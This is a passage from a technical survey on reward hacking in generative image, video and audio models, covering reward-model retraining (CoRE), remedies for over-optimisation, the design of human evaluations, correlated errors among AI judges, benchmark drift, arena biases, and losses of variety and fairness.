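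Their remedy, CoRE, published in September 2026, retrains the reward model throughout the run. Each round works as follows:

1. Take a prompt with a preferred and a less-preferred video from a dataset, which the paper calls real videos.
2. Generate a new video for the prompt, and add noise to the dataset videos to match its noise level.
3. Freeze the generator and update the reward model's scoring layers ten times, with a newly generated video each time.
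4. Freeze the scoring layers and update the generator once.

The reward model's loss compares three kinds of video:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(generated)) − ½ log σ(r(preferred) − r(less preferred))

The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred video above the generator's latest output. With this term alone, the model could learn just to spot generated videos by some irrelevant artefact, so the second term also trains it to tell good dataset videos from bad ones. Suppose the preferred video scores 1.0, the less-preferred one 0.2 and the generated one 1.5. The first term is 0.97 and the second 0.19, so the update mainly lowers the generated video's excessive score.

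CoRE assumes that the preferred dataset video is better than the generated one, without having anyone judge the generated video. This assumption becomes less reasonable as the generator improves.

The generator's loss also has a stopping point. Its reward part is

max(0, r(preferred) − r(generated))

which is zero once the generated video scores as high as the preferred one. This happened in 44% of generator updates. Two other terms keep the reward model's internal features for the generated video close to those for the preferred one, and continue the generator's ordinary training on dataset videos.

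These restraints matter because retraining the reward model isn't enough by itself. Su and colleagues also tested a version that aimed for a fixed high score and didn't match the features:

| Version | Motion | Imaging quality | Average of six VBench scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.06 | 67.91 | 81.4 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 83.6 |
| Retrained reward, fixed target, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 73.4 |
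| CoRE, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 84.1 |

CoRE avoided the collapse and produced much more movement than the starting model. Its overall VBench score, which covers more criteria, rose from 83.96 to 84.92, and its score on the newer VBench-2.0 rose from 56.3 to 58.03. Training took about two hours on four H100 GPUs. But imaging quality stayed below the starting model's, and subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89. Su and colleagues report no human comparison, so it is unclear whether people would accept less sharpness in exchange for more movement.

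The paper's numbers also need checking. Its appendix lists VBench scores for all the runs, and none matches the CoRE row above. The two appendix runs with the full method average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the starting model. For the fixed reward at step 500, the motion score is 54.17 in one table and 67.06 in another. CoRE's last reported checkpoint comes before the worst collapse in the table. Stopping the simpler version at step 300 would have given nearly the same average as the best CoRE result, so an independent comparison of the two would be useful.

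### What to try first

None of these experiments compares all the remedies. A sensible order therefore depends partly on cost and on which fault the developer sees.

1. **Stop early.** Save checkpoints and stop by a held-out evaluator that can detect the likely faults. The FLUX.2 run and the simpler version of CoRE both had better checkpoints before the end, and this remedy takes the least work.
2. **Restrict the updates.** Start with a small KL penalty and increase it only if the outputs still deteriorate. With Flow-GRPO, add GRPO-Guard's correction. With DiffusionNFT or DPO, try NormGuard if contrast and sharpness are drifting. The evidence for both corrections comes from automatic scores, but they are cheap to test.
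3. **Add a reward for the missing quality.** If hands are malformed, use a scorer that notices hands. If the reward ignores the prompt, add one that checks it. ArtifactReward's consistent gains in realism support this step, although AI judges measured them. Pareto-guided optimal transport is an option when differentiable rewards conflict, and it has some support from human raters.
4. **Use an ensemble or GARDO.** Choose scorers with different training data and starting networks, and check on known faulty images that they disagree. The strongest evidence for ensembles comes from text. RSA-FT is a reasonable alternative when the developer backpropagates through the reward and suspects narrow peaks.
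5. **Retrain the reward model.** If the policy now produces faults that the original annotators rarely saw, collect new human comparisons of its current outputs. This costs the most, but it is the only step here that adds human judgement about the new faults. CoRE is cheaper because it needs no new labels, but it is better to wait for a human test and a longer run before relying on it.

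## Checking the trained system with people

Most of the training experiments so far measured success with automatic scores. The training reward can't show whether training worked, because training favours outputs the reward model overrates as well as outputs that are really better.

A second reward model has the same weakness if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose training raises the reward by 1.0, of which 0.4 is real improvement and 0.6 comes from exploiting the first model's errors. On the same scale, a second model with unrelated errors would measure a gain of about 0.4. One that shares half of the exploited errors would measure 0.7, which would look like confirmation of the first model's result.

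### Why automatic judges make the same mistakes

Two judges, like members of an ensemble, can share errors for reasons such as similar training data or a common starting network. For example, PickScore and HPSv2 both adapt CLIP, so both are likely to miss a flaw that CLIP's image encoder barely registers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap in language models that judge text answers. They built ten judges from five open models with two prompts each, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much evidence as

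n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. By this formula, the ten judges count as 3.5.

The overlap was larger among stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. At a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on nearly 5%, so the second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

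Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among frontier judges. These results are for text, but image judges often use the same kinds of model, so they probably have the same problem.

The better automatic tests at least keep the training reward separate from the evaluation. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used a text-reading program to label its training pairs and reserved HPSv3, GenEval and a version of UnifiedReward for evaluation. People then judged text accuracy and visual quality separately, which was sensible. However, the raters were the paper's own authors, and only one of them judged each comparison.

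### Designing the comparison

In a basic human test, a person sees a prompt and two outputs, one from the trained system and one from the starting model, and picks the better one. Inworld's speech model beat a competitor's product, but a win like that is little evidence of what the training did.

The test prompts should not have been used to train the policy or the reward model, or to choose the final checkpoint. Each system should contribute one randomly drawn output per prompt, since picking the best sample by hand is a form of Best-of-N. Raters should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which system made which. They should also be allowed to choose a tie, and the published results should state how ties are counted. If the trained model wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 57% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

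Bhatnagar's comparison of a trained image generator with Best-of-16, described earlier, is a good model for such a test, although the labellers judged whether images were correct rather than which one they liked. The test used 398 new prompts and three labellers who were not authors and didn't know the hypotheses. The same labeller judged both images for a prompt, so a strict labeller affected both systems alike. Most images had one label, but 100 to 133 in each check had a second to measure agreement. Two labellers agreed on 98 of 100 images, far more often than people usually agree on preferences.

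An overall preference can also hide a trade-off, as when Janus-Pro's images became more attractive and less realistic. In *Alchemist* (2025), three trained assessors compared each pair separately on match to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and defects. It helps to ask for an overall choice as well, because the separate answers don't show which criterion matters most to people.

Breaking results down by type of prompt can change the conclusion. Bhatnagar's labellers put the trained generator 5.5 points ahead of Best-of-16 on average, but the two were about equal on the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify where objects go. If the whole gap came from the remaining fifth, the trained generator would be more than 25 points ahead there. Developers should choose the prompt groups before seeing the results. With six groups and no real differences, the chance that at least one looks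 significant at the 5% level is about 26%.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the trained model's true win rate is 55%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with only a 5% chance of declaring a difference when the true rate is 50%. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The numerator works out to about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 780. With that many comparisons, an observed win rate above roughly 53.5% is significant. If the true rate is 55%, the observed rate will exceed that threshold four times out of five.

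| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

If a fifth of comparisons end in ties and the developer drops them, 780 usable answers require about 980 comparisons.

Many tests have been much smaller. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reviewed 37 papers from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen of them had no human evaluation, and many of the others used fewer than 100 samples per model. With 100 comparisons, a test would detect a true win rate of 55% only about one time in six.

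Votes on the same pair are not independent. If three people judge each of 260 pairs and their votes have a correlation of 0.4, the 780 votes are equivalent to about 430 independent votes by the formula above. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their simulated tests with AI judges, treating every vote as independent gave a significant result that disappeared when each pair counted once. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports 12,000 judgments by 12 experts, but they cover only 400 prompts. Once there are enough repeat votes to measure agreement, spending money on new prompts usually improves a win-rate estimate more than spending it on extra raters.

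### A reward's verdict and people's

*Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2025) lets readers compare the two directly. The policy writes short captions for sound recordings. The reward model is built on CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP. A small network trained on human choices turns CLAP's vectors for the recording and the caption into a score. Training reinforces a randomly sampled caption if it scores higher than the policy's default caption. In early runs, the policy gained reward by writing longer captions, so the researchers added a length penalty.

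They then compared the trained policy with the starting one. The table gives the trained policy's win rate according to the reward model and according to people, who could call ties that the human figure leaves out:

| Recordings | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps (public), ordinary | 51.80% | 47.97% |
| AudioCaps, challenging | 59.14% | 53.93% |
| Proprietary, ordinary | 64.51% | 53.41% |
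| Proprietary, challenging | 69.88% | 59.11% |

The reward model overstated the improvement every time, by 4 to 11 points. On ordinary AudioCaps clips, it favoured the trained policy, while people slightly favoured the starting policy.

The gap alone doesn't prove reward hacking. If people disagreed with the reward model at random on 27% of pairs, a 70% win rate by the reward would become 59% by human judgement, even if the policy hadn't exploited the reward model. Random disagreement can pull a win rate towards 50% but not past it, so it couldn't explain a true human win rate below 50% on ordinary AudioCaps, but the measured 48% is within the margin of error of a tie.

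The only human result clearly above 50% is the 59% on challenging proprietary clips, which is based on roughly 200 clips. The 54% on challenging AudioCaps clips has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The challenging sets also favour the trained policy. They consist of clips on which earlier captions did badly, so even a random change to those captions would probably help.

Hegde and colleagues conclude that their reward model matches human judgments better than other automatic measures do. On AudioCaps, it deviated from the human win rates by an average of 4.19 points, only slightly less than the 4.35 points for a general measure of sentence similarity. The study is more useful as a warning that automatic measures can overstate gains. On ordinary proprietary clips, the automatic result of 64.5% suggested a clear improvement, but people barely noticed one.

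### Tests that stop tracking people

An automatic test can agree with people when it comes out and lose that agreement as generators improve. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this benchmark drift and measured it in GenEval, the object-detector test that Flow-GRPO also used as a reward. They collected 23,226 human annotations on images from eight generators, with three people judging whether each image matched its prompt. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

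| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's score is within 3 points of human judgement for the oldest generator but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It ranks Gemini, which people ranked first, below Bagel and Qwen-Image. GenEval's detector was trained on ordinary photographs and can fail on newer images. For example, it labelled a dining table generated by Bagel as a bench.

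With longer, rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, so GenEval can measure almost no further improvement. *EPIC* (2026) found similar errors when GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked incorrect and rated 190 of them correct, though this was a model's judgment rather than a person's.

Drift also affects training. If the detector rejects a correct picture of a table, a generator can raise its reward by drawing tables that the detector recognizes, and a test with the same detector will show this as an improvement.

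The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. People judged that the best generator got every element right on only 35.8% of prompts. The automatic scorer, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model about each element separately and combines the answers. It scores a correct image higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% when the same model answers one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues expect the separate questions to drift less, but say regular human audits will still be necessary.

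Comparing outputs side by side may also help. In *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model compared edited images in pairs, and the resulting ranking of image generators had a correlation of 0.86 with human votes on LMArena, a public arena. Rankings from single scores had a correlation of only 0.36. The pairwise method did worse on edits that combine several source images, with a correlation of 0.50. These correlations are based on about ten generators and measure agreement with LMArena's voters, who have their own biases.

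### What public arenas measure

In a typical arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two outputs from unnamed systems and picks one. The ranking reflects which systems these visitors tend to prefer on the prompts they happen to enter. An arena has two advantages over a developer's own test: the developer doesn't choose the prompts, and the systems face current rivals.

Arenas also collect enough votes to make random error small. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes LMArena as the largest arena for images, with millions of votes. Alibaba's AI Arena requires at least 10,000 comparisons before it reports a model's rating. With that many independent votes, the margin of error on a win rate would be about 1 percentage point, or 7 Elo points. However, more votes don't remove a bias that the voters share.

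Little is usually known about who votes. *3D Arena* (2025), which covers generated 3D objects, reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of eight per user. Roughly 300 people, or 3.7% of users, cast more than 50 votes each, so together they supplied at least 12% of all votes and possibly far more. The paper reports no sign that a few heavy voters dominate.

Voters also respond to things other than quality. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena for text models, lists writing style, response speed and careless reading as possible biases. Public arenas for video and speech may have similar problems, since a voter can judge a clip by its opening seconds or listen on poor speakers. Good figures on voters in those arenas are hard to find.

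A single ranking also doesn't show what people were voting on. In *BAFIS* (2026), visitors voted separately on social bias, image quality and match to the prompt. The order of the generators depended on the question, and DALL·E 3 fared worse against FLUX.1-dev when the question was perceived quality. With only 459 comparisons, the exact order is uncertain.

The best-measured bias in people's judgments of images is toward attractive faces. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, told 47 people that they were ranking AI-generated faces, although half were real photographs. Even when comparing two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect persisted but was weaker when the instructions asked about image quality rather than aesthetic preference.

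The researchers then simulated an arena from these rankings. Attractive AI-generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. This lead is larger than the 78 points Qwen-Image-2.0 gained from reinforcement learning. The simulation used only faces, chosen for a large gap in attractiveness, so the effect on a general arena should be much smaller. People also rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so liking an image may have led them to rate its face as more attractive.

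Votes from the Arena leaderboard are now also used as training data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million of these votes, after filtering out careless voters. New Arena votes on a generator trained with such a reward model still show what Arena voters like, but they are weaker evidence that other people would agree, because training may have fitted the generator to any biases those voters have.

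### Loss of variety

People who compare single images can't tell when a generator keeps producing the same picture. Each portrait may win its comparison even if they all show nearly the same face.

Strong optimisation reduces variety, as noted earlier, and *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports nearly identical characters and camera angles after GRPO.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss in FLUX.1-dev. They wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts and lighting, then trained the generator on HPS-v2.1:

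| Version | HPS-v2.1 (the reward) | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Range of layouts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.517 |
| Their method | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

The generator's range of styles fell by three-quarters after Flow-GRPO training. The prompts had named the styles, so the generator was following prompts less closely as well as losing variety.

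HPS-v2.1, which scores an image vector against a text vector, tends to overrate smooth, glossy images, so the researchers change the reward. They first keep the generator fixed and learn a vector b that raises the scores of clean images. Then, during training, they replace each text vector e with e + 2b, apart from some rescaling. With this change, making images glossier presumably earns less additional reward.

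The variety measures are automatic, so they don't show how much variety people notice. To test this, evaluators could show people two grids of eight images, each grid from a different system but all made for the same prompt, and ask which grid offers more useful choices. A second pair of grids could use eight different prompts, to reveal any house style that appears whatever the user asks for.

### Whose preferences the system learns

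Optimising for an average preference can also change who appears in the pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took generated images of people and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise a reward model's score. With prompts that didn't mention race, optimising for HPS or ImageReward turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images that a classifier labelled as White. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

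These experiments changed one image at a time without changing the generator's weights, so fine-tuning might have smaller effects. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, and the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. They also adjusted the starting noise for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With one generator, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the HPSv2.1 score increased even though the new image contradicted the prompt.

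Mannering and colleagues reduced this bias by subtracting an estimate of attractiveness from the score. This cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They didn't train a generator on the corrected score. The attractiveness estimate also comes from a model trained on one set of labels, so the correction carries over those labellers' tastes.

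Even an unbiased average can serve some people badly. Suppose 60% of users prefer saturated colours and 40% prefer muted ones. A strongly optimised generator will make everything saturated and win 60% of comparisons in a human test, but its win rate would be 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Few evaluations allow results to be split this way. Many use a handful of experts or researchers, and *BAFIS* collected votes in English and German but no personally identifiable information, which protects voters but makes it hard to compare groups.

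One option is to learn a separate reward for each user, as in the Pick-a-Pic experiment described earlier. Another is to let users state what they want, using a reward model that accepts written criteria, such as the one from Jin and colleagues. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* takes a related approach and adds separate scores for whether the image includes what the prompt requests and whether it leaves out what the prompt doesn't request.

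Written criteria help only if the generator also receives them and was rewarded in training for following them. They also don't determine what the system should do when a user asks only for "a portrait of a doctor". For such requests, developers could train the system to produce a varied set of portraits and test it by showing people the whole set.
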